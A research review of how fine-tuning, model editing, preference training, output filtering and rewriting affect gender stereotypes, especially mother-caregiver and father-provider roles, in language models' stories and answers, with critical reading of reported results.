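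Tuned models don't favour women in every kind of story. *Neutrality Bites* describes 23,800 story completions by six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OLMo 3 7B. In each, a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and the model continues the story in up to three sentences. The researchers classified the animal by the pronouns the model used for it.

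| Pronouns for the animal | Models, all four places | Models, river only | People, river only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or none | 57.2% | 65.6% | 46.7% |
| Male | 40.6% | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| Female | 2.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% |

The last column comes from 1,327 people who continued almost the same sentence in an online survey. The survey only asked about the river, so the fairer comparison is with the models' river animals, and there people wrote about five times as many female animals as the models did. The ratio is about six when all four places are included. The models also wrote fewer male animals about the river than people did, but the relative difference was much smaller. When the models gave an animal a sex, it was female 8% of the time, compared with 25% for people.

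The researchers speculate that developers may have trained models to use neutral language to avoid gender bias. The experiment didn't test this, since it included no base models and didn't vary the training. "It" is also a normal English word for an animal, and nearly half of the people avoided "he" and "she" too. If developers do encourage neutrality, they don't do so consistently. The animal had neutral pronouns or none in 85% of OLMo 3's stories but only 33% of GPT-5.1's, and GPT-5.1 used them less often than the older GPT-4o did.

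OLMo 3 made most workers women in Gadhia's narratives, but here it wrote more than three male animals for every female one. The surplus of women may therefore be limited to stories about jobs or human adults. Masoudian and colleagues likewise found mostly male words in children's stories when the request named no trait.

Prompts that sent the animal to a kitchen did not produce more female characters, and only 1.8% of the animals there were female. This is weak evidence about domestic roles because the prompt specified the setting, and counting pronouns doesn't show whether the animal cooked for anyone.

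### Women at work and men in care

When a chatbot makes lawyers women where it used to make them men, women do more paid work in its stories, but men do no more caregiving. In set A of the invented example, the share of accountants who are women rises from 50% to 80%, and the few male nannies disappear.

Something similar happened in OLMo 7B. The table shows, in percentage points, women's share of the answers that mentioned only one sex minus their share in the pretraining data.

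| Group of jobs | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemakers, housekeepers, cleaners and janitors | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Caretakers and support workers | −2 | +10 | +34 |
| Nannies, hairdressers, personal trainers and similar | −6 | +3 | +18 |
| Engineers, architects and drafters | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Managers, administrators and similar | −6 | +18 | +44 |
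| Construction workers and similar | −7 | +5 | +10 |

Women's share rose most in engineering and management, which weakens the association between men and well-paid work. It also rose in all three groups that include domestic or caring work. Among caretakers and support workers, it went from about half in the pretraining data to roughly five in six after preference training.

Newer models also show few men in caring jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues found that women's share of engineers was higher in the profiles than in the American workforce, but so was their already high share of nurses, childcare workers and housekeepers. Men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

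The same profiles included salaries, which are relevant to the provider half of the stereotype. In three of the four models, the median difference between women's and men's pay in the same job was zero, compared with $7,592 in men's favour in US statistics for those jobs. This comparison covers only jobs for which a model wrote profiles of both women and men, and a salary doesn't show whether anyone else depends on it.

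These studies cannot show how often chatbots write about fathers who stay at home. Labour statistics count only people in paid work, so researchers who use them as the standard usually leave out anyone who cares for a family without pay. Gadhia excluded "housewife" for this reason. Thaler and colleagues included "homemaker", but their results after tuning combine it with cleaners, housekeepers and janitors. Even a separate figure for homemakers would cover only characters defined by domestic work, not a father with a job who also puts his children to bed.

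Counting workers by sex also reveals little about a female character's life outside work. A model could make Emma a lawyer and still have her collect the children from school while David stays at the office. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found that women outnumbered men in generated biographies and profiles, but that the models described the two differently. They warn in the abstract that simply increasing a group's presence may spread more biased descriptions of that group.

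Gadhia found a difference of this kind in narratives whose prompts stated the person's sex. Before tuning, OLMo 3's narratives about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men. Tuning made the narratives about men much more varied but had less effect on those about women, leaving them about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men. The measure doesn't identify what the narratives about women had in common, so it cannot show whether a focus on care made them more alike.

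The narratives could help answer that question. Gadhia's prompt covered each person's background, daily life and difficulties, so some of the characters probably have children and partners. Readers could compare the roles that the base model and each later version give these parents. If tuning has only moved women into paid work, more of the mothers should have jobs in the later versions, while the fathers do no more childcare than before.

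## Trials of fine-tuning aimed at gender stereotypes

Unlike a debiasing prompt, targeted fine-tuning has a lasting effect on the model, so it applies even when a parent asks for a bedtime story without mentioning stereotypes. It also affects requests that have nothing to do with gender, so researchers need to check whether the training has made those responses worse as well as whether it has reduced stereotyping.

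Trials of fine-tuning aimed at gender stereotypes have mostly tested the models on pronouns, job titles and pairs of sentences. No published trial appears to have recorded which parent does the childcare or the paid work in a fine-tuned model's stories.

### Training on both versions of a sentence

Trhlik and colleagues added gender-reversed copies of sentences to the pretraining text of their small models, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. For example, "She left work early to collect the children" is copied as "He left work early to collect the children", and the model trains on both. Researchers usually fine-tune larger models on a much smaller set of such pairs.

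Suppose a collection has 100 sentences that begin "She left work early to" and 100 that begin "He left work early to". Thirty of the women and ten of the men are collecting children. After a gender-reversed copy of every sentence is added, each pronoun begins 200 sentences, 40 of which are about collecting children. A model that learned this text perfectly would give women and men the same 20% chance of collecting children. The method can therefore even out the roles each gender is given as well as how often each appears, though a short round of fine-tuning may move the model only part of the way. Some researchers train on the reversed copies alone. Here, those copies would show 10% of the women and 30% of the men collecting children, which could overcorrect the model.

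Swapping gendered words mechanically can also produce false or ungrammatical sentences. "She was seven months pregnant" becomes "He was seven months pregnant", which is almost never true, and "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes false. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so a mechanical swap can choose the wrong one. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that such text differs too much from the model's pretraining data, and that training on it makes the model less fluent.

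Their version starts with ordinary swaps in news commentary, then has Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. The model being debiased helps filter the results. A sentence counts as unclear if its possible rewordings vary widely in meaning. The researchers discard the least clear 30% and fine-tune on the rest.

The table shows results for GPT-2 and for BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences. The ideal bias score is 50. Higher relevance is better because it reflects a stronger preference for sense over nonsense.

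| Model and training | StereoSet bias | StereoSet relevance | CrowS-Pairs bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 60.0 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT, simple swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| BERT, swaps with context | 57.8 | 78.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 63.2 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, simple swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, swaps with context | 56.1 | 75.3 | 50.8 |

Adding context prevented most of the damage to relevance, but it reduced bias only modestly, especially in BERT. The bias scores have to be read alongside the relevance scores, because a model that guessed at random would also get the ideal bias score of 50. One rival method, which deletes information about gender from BERT's internal activity, achieved a StereoSet bias score of 49.2, which is close to ideal. But its relevance score was 50.3, meaning that BERT preferred sensible text to nonsense only about half the time, as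 it would by guessing.

Parihar and colleagues also looked at the 20 gendered words that GPT-2 rated most likely to come next in StereoSet's sentences. The most common counts were 13 female words and 7 male ones before training, and 12 and 8 after training with either kind of swap. This test is closer to writing than choosing between finished sentences is, but it covers only one word, so "mother" counts the same whether the sentence goes on to describe her cooking dinner or chairing a meeting.

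Training may still reduce bias more than prompting does. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models infer emotions from captions that differed only in the person's gender. Fine-tuning on augmented data meaningfully reduced the bias, while prompts alone did not. This bears on the stereotype that women are more emotional, but the models were labeling emotions rather than writing stories.

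### Changing a small part of the model

In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only the part of a model that they thought most responsible for gender bias. They gave models prompts such as "The nurse smiled because" and measured how much each layer changed the numbers that represent the text. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last layer changed them most. This measure counts any change, whether or not it concerns gender, so the result is weak evidence that the bias is located there.

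They then trained that block to treat "he" and "she" equally. The paper's formula adds the two pronouns' probabilities, and minimising that sum would push both toward zero. The results suggest that the training instead rewarded both pronouns.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The pronoun gap is the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a job title, so zero is ideal. The next column is based on prompts that reveal the person's gender with "his" or "her", and shows the probability of the matching pronoun minus that of the other. MMLU is the broad knowledge test used in some of the prompting trials.

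| Method | Pronoun gap | Match with stated gender | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.331 | 0.532 | 72.4% |
| Debiasing prompt | 0.169 | 0.583 | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.013 | 0.007 | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuning the last block | 0.096 | 0.670 | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning the whole model almost eliminated the gap, but the model then ignored gender even when the prompt stated it. For example, it might call a mother in a story "he" about as often as "she". Fine-tuning one block avoided this problem in Qwen, but in Llama 3 8B it lowered the match with the stated gender from 0.527 to 0.390. Fine-tuning one block also reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.2% to 36.9%. The model lost about a quarter of its correct answers, although Qin and colleagues call the decline slight.

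Another drawback is that the method balanced the pronouns by making the text more uniform. Before training, Llama 3 8B continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 50% of the time and "he" 5% of the time. After training, each had a probability of about 50%. The combined probability of the two pronouns rose from 55% to more than 99%, leaving almost no chance of a sentence such as "The nurse smiled because the baby had stopped crying."

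Qin and colleagues report that the method also worked for "caretaker", but that word can mean someone who looks after a building. The training and test prompts use different combinations of the same jobs and sentence patterns, so the trial gives little evidence of how the method works on unfamiliar text. It also measures which sex is paired with a job, not what the person does at home.

Other methods edit selected parameters directly. Qin and colleagues tried four existing ones on Llama 3.2 3B, and all four overcorrected the model. For the nurse prompt, "she" fell from 53% to 0% and "he" rose from 2% to 100%.

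*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an editing method that aims to make two sentences equally likely instead of replacing one answer with another. One pair is "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". Small additional networks learn which changes to a few of the model's blocks will bring the two probabilities together. To protect the model's general command of language, training also penalizes changes that alter the probability of a nonsense version, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys."

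| Model | StereoSet gender bias, before | StereoSet gender bias, after | Change in relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 | 49.4 | −8.8 points |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 | 48.6 | −4.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 | 46.2 | −8.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 | 49.2 | −13.4 points |

These reductions are much larger than those from swapped sentences. In the same trial, counterfactual data augmentation lowered GPT-2 medium's bias score only to 63.3, but it hardly affected relevance. The 13-point loss in relevance from editing is substantial, although the BiasEdit paper describes the harm as little or none. Llama 3's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions also fell, from 70.0% to 65.2%.

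The bias scores may also overstate how well BiasEdit works. The small networks appear to have calculated each edit from the same test sentences that the researchers then used to measure bias. If so, the scores show that BiasEdit can balance sentences it has already been given, which is easier than balancing new ones. The researchers also ran a test with the key words replaced by synonyms. Llama 3 scored 45.4 on this version before any editing, compared with 72.3 on the original wording, so the StereoSet result depends heavily on particular words. Mistral's score on the synonyms moved further from 50 after editing, from 48.2 to 58.2. The researchers acknowledge that they tested single sentences, not generated text.

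### Keeping the facts about gender

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to reduce a model's gender stereotypes while keeping the gender information in words like "mother". A bedtime story, for example, needs to call a mother "she" without assuming that she stays at home. The researchers wanted "he" and "she" to be about equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because", but wanted the model to keep preferring "he" after "The king laughed because".

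Researchers recorded a model's internal activity for 219 stereotyped job titles and 13 factual pairs such as "king" and "queen". They then edited about a third of the model's layers to remove patterns of activity that varied with the stereotypes. The method leaves in place patterns that are much more closely related to factual gender than to the stereotypes.

To measure the result, they fitted an equation to the model's pronouns:

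*P*(he) − *P*(she) = *a* × stereotype + *b* × factual gender + constant

Each word has a stereotype rating and a factual gender rating from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A successful method should bring *a*, the effect of the stereotype rating on the model's output, close to zero and leave *b*, the effect of the factual rating, unchanged.

| Model | *a*, before | *a*, after | *b*, before | *b*, after |
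|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.209 |

The influence of stereotypes fell by about half, but the influence of factual gender fell by more than a third. Without the step that protects factual gender, Llama 2 13B scored 0.098 for the influence of stereotypes and 0.159 for the influence of factual gender. The step therefore preserved some factual knowledge but left slightly more stereotyping. In Llama 2 7B it made little difference to either. Accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points across the three models.

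The method also reduced stereotyping on WinoBias and in translations into German and Czech, but these tests, like the pronoun tests, concern job titles. Success in one family of models may also not carry over to another. When Qin and colleagues applied an earlier version to Qwen2.5 7B, the pronoun gap grew from 0.33 to 0.45.

Limisiewicz and colleagues removed about 99% of the measured link between gender stereotypes and internal activity in the layers of Llama 2 13B that they edited. Stereotypes still had about half their original influence on the model's pronouns, so the model must have retained information about stereotypes that the method did not measure or remove.

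### Whether debiasing removes a stereotype or hides it

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had raised this problem with word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured a word's bias by how far it leaned towards "he" or "she", and removed that lean from words that should be neutral. Another team trained new embeddings that confined most gender information to a single number, which users could discard. Both methods worked well by Bolukbasi's measure, but Gonen and Goldberg argued that they mostly hid the bias, because words with the same stereotype stayed close to each other.

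A small calculation shows why. Suppose "nurse" and "caregiver" have a similarity of 0.60, and each leans towards "she" by 0.2. This shared lean adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. Removing it and rescaling gives 0.56 / 0.96, or 0.58, so the two words are almost as close as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other words that people associate with women.

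Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embeddings and used a program to sort their debiased versions into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time for Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and 85.6% for the other method. The association of women's names with family words and men's names with career words also remained statistically significant after both methods. They don't report the size of that association, so it may have weakened.

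A language model could have the same problem. Training might stop it from linking "she" directly with the home but leave "gentle", "baby" and "kitchen" closely linked. A test that only compared "he" with "she" would not detect these remaining links, but the model might still put the character in the kitchen when asked for a story about a gentle woman.

Later evidence partly supports the objection. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) reports that debiasing a model after pretraining does little to change how it represents gender internally. However, representing gender is not necessarily stereotyping, since a model has to represent a mother as a woman to write about her correctly. Researchers therefore also need to test what the model writes, and Muthukumarana and colleagues call for tests designed for stories.

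Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, train on a model's predictions instead of looking for a gender direction. Their method, HEIMAT, begins with prompts that bring out the model's own associations, such as one about the job of a young woman who often appears in a hospital. It then creates versions that differ only in the person described and compares the probabilities of every possible next word. Fine-tuning minimises

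penalty = average over versions of KL(*pᵢ* ‖ *p̄*)

where *pᵢ* is the set of probabilities for one version, *p̄* is their average, and KL measures how far one set is from the other. The penalty is zero only if the model makes the same predictions for everyone. This covers "nurse" and "doctor" as well as "he" and "she", so it should affect some associations that pronoun training misses.

HEIMAT lowered Llama 2's gender bias score from 70.6 to 55.5 on StereoSet and from 60.3 to 54.1 on CrowS-Pairs, while its average score on a set of language tasks barely changed, from 52.3 to 52.0. In BERT, HEIMAT also weakened associations on a sentence version of the Word Embedding Association Test. This is some evidence of an internal change, but the test doesn't check whether stereotyped words remain close to one another, so the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found may still be there. Identical predictions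 for men and women are also a poor goal when gender is factually relevant, as in a sentence about pregnancy. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot yet distinguish harmful stereotypes from harmless common knowledge.

### Preference training on complete answers

Preference training can teach a model from whole answers instead of single words. The trials used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its penalty for each pair is

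−ln σ(β × [ln(preferred now / preferred before) − ln(rejected now / rejected before)])

"Before" is the probability that the model gave an answer at the start of training, and "now" is the probability it gives that answer during training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The penalty falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

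Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *GenderAlign*, created about 8,000 questions, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and preferred answers, and a version of Llama 2 without preference training wrote the rejected ones. One question is whether it is normal for women to cook at home, and a biased answer would be that it is, because cooking is their traditional role. Human checkers found gender bias in only about half of the rejected answers but judged all of them to be of lower quality, so the training taught the model to write better answers as well as less biased ones.

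This trial comes closest to testing preference training on longer text. Three people ranked free-text answers to 836 new questions from least biased (three points) to most biased (one point).

| Preference training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| General harmlessness data | 1.91 | 2.01 |
| GenderAlign | 2.51 | 2.35 |

People ranked GenderAlign's answers as the least biased, and three AI judges agreed. But rankings don't show how large the improvement was. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, and many invited the model to endorse a sexist opinion. A model can reject such opinions and still act on the stereotype, as Bai and colleagues found with GPT-4.

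The trained 7B model's bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell from 2.2 to 0.3, but it answered only 30.7% of all the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing among the three options. Its low bias score is therefore weak evidence that training reduced stereotyping. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) provides better evidence, finding that training on GenderAlign reduced bias in the newer Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, though this result also comes from question answering.

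Preference training may also not suit some goals. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B combine agentic and communal words when describing workers, as in the invented sentence "Known for being decisive yet caring, the engineer excelled." Fine-tuning on example sentences succeeded, but preference training failed. This trial addresses traits more directly than the pronoun tests do, but the model may call an engineer caring without giving the engineer a caregiving role, such as looking after children.

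Training on one bias can worsen others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on BBQ's gender questions, including one about whether a man or a woman would be the better preschool teacher. All three models then answered significantly fewer ambiguous questions about physical appearance correctly. Accuracy also fell on some ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. In HEIMAT, training BERT on gender and race moved its CrowS-Pairs score for sexual orientation closer to 50, but moved its score for age further away, from 55.2 to 63.2.

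Paraschou and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues, who wrote morally ambiguous stories with controlled character genders, paired them with neutral judgments, and trained models on them through ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. The training reportedly lowered gender bias on BBQ, but that result doesn't show whether the models' own stories changed.

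## Trials of filtering and rewriting the output

Output filtering acts on the text a model has produced, so a company can apply it to a commercial chatbot whose weights it cannot change. Suppose a chatbot writes a story in which Emma cooks dinner while David finishes a contract. Software could block the story, leaving the reader with a refusal or nothing. It could have the chatbot write eight versions and show the one it rates least biased, perhaps one in which David cooks. Or it could rewrite the story so that Emma and David both cook.

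### Polite stories and filters built for insults

Blocking suits text that is harmful by itself, such as slurs and threats. The story about Emma and David contains nothing offensive, and the stereotype shows only across many stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues hold that, unless a request mentions the child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the bedtime stories a chatbot offers. A single story can't show whether a chatbot meets that standard.

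A filter that reads one story at a time has no good rule for balancing the roles. Suppose the mother cooks and the father earns in 75 of 100 stories, and the parents swap roles in the other 25. If the filter passes everything, the split stays at 75 to 25. If it blocks every story in which the mother cooks, only stories in which the father cooks remain, and the chatbot can no longer write about a common kind of family. An even split would require removing 50 of the 75, but nothing in any single story shows whether it should be one of the 50.

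In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026), Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed show how a difference between texts about women and men can pass output filters. They collected 450,000 continuations of openings such as "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Groups of texts about sexual violence, which mostly concerned women in the early models, had disappeared by GPT-4. But GPT-5, used without an added system instruction, mentioned breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 continuations about men and none of 10,000 about women. Three automatic classifiers rated the texts about men and breast cancer as harmless, and human readers found nothing demeaning in the 23 they checked.

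Wyer and colleagues regard this as a new form of discrimination. That is debatable, because "Men can" invites a surprising fact, such as that men can get breast cancer, which many people don't know. GPT-5 also refused 11.5% of the prompts about women but only 0.6% of those about men, so the two sets of texts are not fully comparable. Wyer and colleagues also list caregiving among the subjects that became more common only in texts about men, which goes against the caregiver-provider stereotype. The experiment is good evidence that filters miss differences between large sets of texts, but it doesn't show that they miss this stereotype in particular.

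*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for cleaning training text with three guardrails, which are programs that check text for unsafe content. On single sentences, three of the four filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail, and 2,948 sentences in the representation and toxicity category passed all four filters.

### Choosing among several continuations

*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that compares alternatives while the model is still writing. To build the method's scoring model, the researchers had five chatbots answer 6,000 prompts that mentioned people of a particular age, gender, race or religion. GPT-4 rated how stereotyped each answer was, and the researchers paired the most and least biased answers to the same prompt. They kept 4,195 pairs whose ratings clearly differed, and people also checked the pairs. They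 used direct preference optimization to train a version of Llama 3 8B to favour the less biased answers.

The method scores unfinished text by comparing this model with an untrained copy:

score = sum over tokens of (1/*k*) × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here *k* is the token's position in the text. A token raises the score if fairness training made it more likely. The weight shrinks as *k* grows, so in a text of 512 tokens, the first 128 carry about 80% of the total weight. A stereotype in the last paragraph of a story would affect the score much less than one in the opening.

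In the main test, BiasFilter scored up to eight candidates after every 128 tokens and kept the best four. The chatbot continued from them. After the last round, the text with the highest score became the answer.

The table shows GPT-4's ratings for gender, from 0 to 99, where lower is better. In the continuation task, the model continues a given text, and in the conversation task, it replies to a message. In one of the rival methods, each model rewrote its own text to remove stereotypes.

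| Task and model | No debiasing | Model rewrites its own text | BiasFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, Llama 3 8B | 15.8 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Continuation, Mistral 7B | 22.3 | 21.1 | 15.8 |
| Continuation, Qwen2.5 14B | 19.4 | 19.3 | 15.2 |
| Continuation, Llama 2 7B | 11.2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Conversation, Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Conversation, Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Conversation, Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
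| Conversation, Llama 2 7B | 7.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 |

BiasFilter lowered the gender score by 18% to 55%. It also lowered GPT-4o's score on continuations from 10.4 to 6.7, without access to that model's weights. For Llama 3 8B in conversation, ARGS, which also uses a reward model to guide the writing, did better than BiasFilter, with a score of 8.6. Rewriting hardly helped with continuations and increased bias in three of the four conversation tests.

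In GPT-4's instructions, scores below 40 meant neutral and balanced text, and every average in the table is well below that. BiasFilter may have made mild text slightly milder or removed a few very biased answers, and the averages don't show which. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings that the scoring model was trained on, so the test partly measures how well that model learned to match GPT-4's ratings. Those ratings may miss subtle stereotypes, since GPT-4 rejected sexist statements in Bai and colleagues' tests but still tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop.

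The paper's examples are stated opinions. When a user asked why people associate women with sewing, Qwen2.5 14B wrote that the work suited women's temperament. With BiasFilter, it wrote that people should divide work by ability, not gender. Opinions like these are much easier to score than a story that simply shows a woman sewing.

Even a scoring model that detected which parent does the caregiving would not balance a set of stories, because always picking the highest-scoring candidate can overcorrect one chatbot and undercorrect another. Suppose a chatbot puts the mother at home in 75% of stories and the father in the rest, and the filter picks a story with a father at home whenever at least one of eight independent candidates has one. The filter will find one in 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of cases, which is a larger imbalance than the original. If the chatbot puts the mother at home in 95% of stories,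 the filter will find a father at home in only 34% of cases.

The method also requires much more computation. Generating eight candidates in each of four rounds can take up to 4,096 tokens for a 512-token answer, eight times the usual amount, and the scoring model must process them all. A company could generate the candidates in parallel to shorten the wait, but this would not reduce the computation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the added delay. They found that 128 tokens between checks gave the best balance of time and bias, because more frequent checks took longer and less frequent ones gave the scoring model less influence. The filtered text was generally about as fluent and varied as before.

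### Asking a model to edit out the bias

In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on everyday texts that often mention housework. Purdah refers to South Asian customs that restrict women's visibility and social roles, partly through concealing clothing. The researchers used mT0-xxl, an open multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to write daily to-do lists, descriptions of hobbies and values, and stories.

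The texts were about 48 kinds of people, covering every combination of religion (Hindu or Muslim), gender (female or male), marital status (married, divorced, widowed or single) and number of children (none, one or many). Six of the ten languages were Indo-Aryan (Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi and Urdu) and four were Dravidian (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu). The model wrote 70 texts for each combination of person, task and language, for a total of 100,800. A translation program translated them into English for scoring.

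The researchers collected 301 words for stereotypes from published research and assigned them to the identities they concern. They then added synonyms, most of them found by software, which brought the list to 923 words. Each identity has a bias score for each task. A word raises the score if it is frequent in the texts for that identity and task, and raises it more if it is rare in the other texts.

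The to-do lists linked women most clearly with the home. Words such as "housewife", "clean" and "chore" stood out for Hindu and Muslim women, especially wives and mothers. One text in Bengali stated that the most important thing for Hindu women was keeping the house successful, clean and tidy. In descriptions of hobbies and values, "family", "household" and "housewife" stood out for women whatever their marital status. Stories about divorced and widowed women featured "home" and "lose", while those about single men featured "lonely". The evidence that men were linked with providing is weaker. "Responsibility" stood out slightly in men's to-do lists, but the word can refer to many things besides earning money.

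To-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages scored an average of 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men. The word lists used for scoring differ by sex, so the gap doesn't mean that women did seven times as much housework. "Cook", "laundry" and "childcare" count as stereotypes for women, and "breadwinner", "provide" and "repair" for men. Cooking on a man's to-do list therefore adds nothing to his score. The women's word lists are also longer, with 234 to 376 words per identity compared with 139 to 239 for men.

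The researchers then had the same model edit its texts with two instructions. The simple instruction was to remove bias, make only the necessary changes and preserve the meaning. The detailed instruction was almost the same but listed marital status, number of children, gender and religion as the sources of bias.

In the Indo-Aryan languages, neither edit produced a change distinguishable from chance in any of the three tasks. The average score for to-do lists fell only from 0.177 to 0.174 with the detailed instruction. In the Dravidian languages, the to-do list average fell from 0.125 to 0.109 with the simple instruction and to 0.100 with the detailed one. Both edits also lowered scores for hobbies and values in those languages, though the evidence was clearer for the detailed instruction. The stories did not clearly improve in either language family.

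Rinki and colleagues attribute the difference between the language families to purdah, which is more common where people speak Indo-Aryan languages. The model may also edit some languages better than others, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. mT0-xxl dates from 2022, so a current chatbot might edit all ten languages better.

The instructions may have limited the effect, because the meaning had to stay the same. If a list has a wife cleaning, cooking and washing clothes, giving those chores to the husband would change its meaning, so an edit that follows the instructions can remove an insult but can't reassign the housework. The score is also an imperfect measure of success, because it counts pleasant words such as "happy" as stereotypes of married people, and the published averages after editing combine women and men. The lower Dravidian scores may therefore have little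 to do with housework.

### Neutral words and unchanged roles

Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, trained another rewriting system for a competition in inclusive wording, where systems replaced words such as "fireman" with "firefighter". They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their system came third of nine and scored 80% on each of three measures: removing assumptions about gender, using neutral terms, and keeping the text fluent and faithful to the original. A language model judged the output, and human experts checked some of its decisions.

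An invented example shows why a perfect score would not settle who does the care:

- Before: "Emma left work early because she had to collect the children. David stayed because he had a deadline."
- After: "Emma left work early because they had to collect the children. David stayed because they had a deadline."

The pronouns are neutral, but Emma still collects the children and David still works late. Replacing the names with "one parent" and "the other parent" would hide their genders, though readers might still assume that the mother collects the children. It would also hide the father's gender in any text where he already collected them. *Neutrality Bites* similarly warns that preferring neutral language may contribute to erasing marginalised perspectives and identities.

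Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's other system answered sexist statements by changing a model's internal activity as it wrote. It turned "Boys are careless" into a claim that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility, which treats everyone equally but keeps the insult.

In some languages, inclusive wording makes gender more visible. Polish often uses masculine nouns for mixed groups and even for individual women. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, trained models on linguists' edits that add or restore feminine forms. The best model, Bielik-11B, made 56% of the required changes, and 64% of its changes were correct. Without this training, both figures were below 1%. The edits can reveal that a group of teachers includes women, but they don't change what anyone in the text does.

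### Rules for a whole set of stories

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* explains the difference between rules for each text and rules for a collection.

This 2021 paper uses the example of a model that writes biographies. A developer might require every biography to be about a scientist and half of them to be about women. A filter can check the first requirement one text at a time, but the second applies only to the whole set.

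If a chatbot writes 75 stories with the mother at home and 25 with the father at home, a sampling rule could keep every father story and a random third of the mother stories. That gives an even split but discards half of what the chatbot wrote. If the original split were 95 to 5, the rule would discard 90%. If the chatbot always put the mother at home, there would be no father stories to keep.

*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) describes a quota based on a running count of generated engineers. Once men have filled their share of the planned set, the software removes any additional men. The paper illustrates this with a toy example of twelve engineers, nine of them men.

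In trials with real models, researchers have tried to reach the desired share by training the model. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) reports an attempt to make half of a GPT-2 model's biographies about women. The share about women rose from 7.4% to 35.6%.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, tried this with children's stories by Gemma 2 9B. Each story began "Once upon a time there was a", followed by a profession. Only 18% of the lawyers were women. Asking for male and female characters with roughly equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions but left much of it. The researchers then scored each story *h* = 1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if the sex was unclear, and trained the model to minimise

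penalty = (average *h*)² + *λ* × distance from the original model

The researchers summed this penalty over eight professions, using 64 new stories about each at every training step. The number *λ* sets how strongly the training preserves the model's original behaviour. The most effective version left less than a third of the imbalance that remained with the 2020 method, and the researchers saw no loss of quality in sample stories. Of six professions left out of the training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

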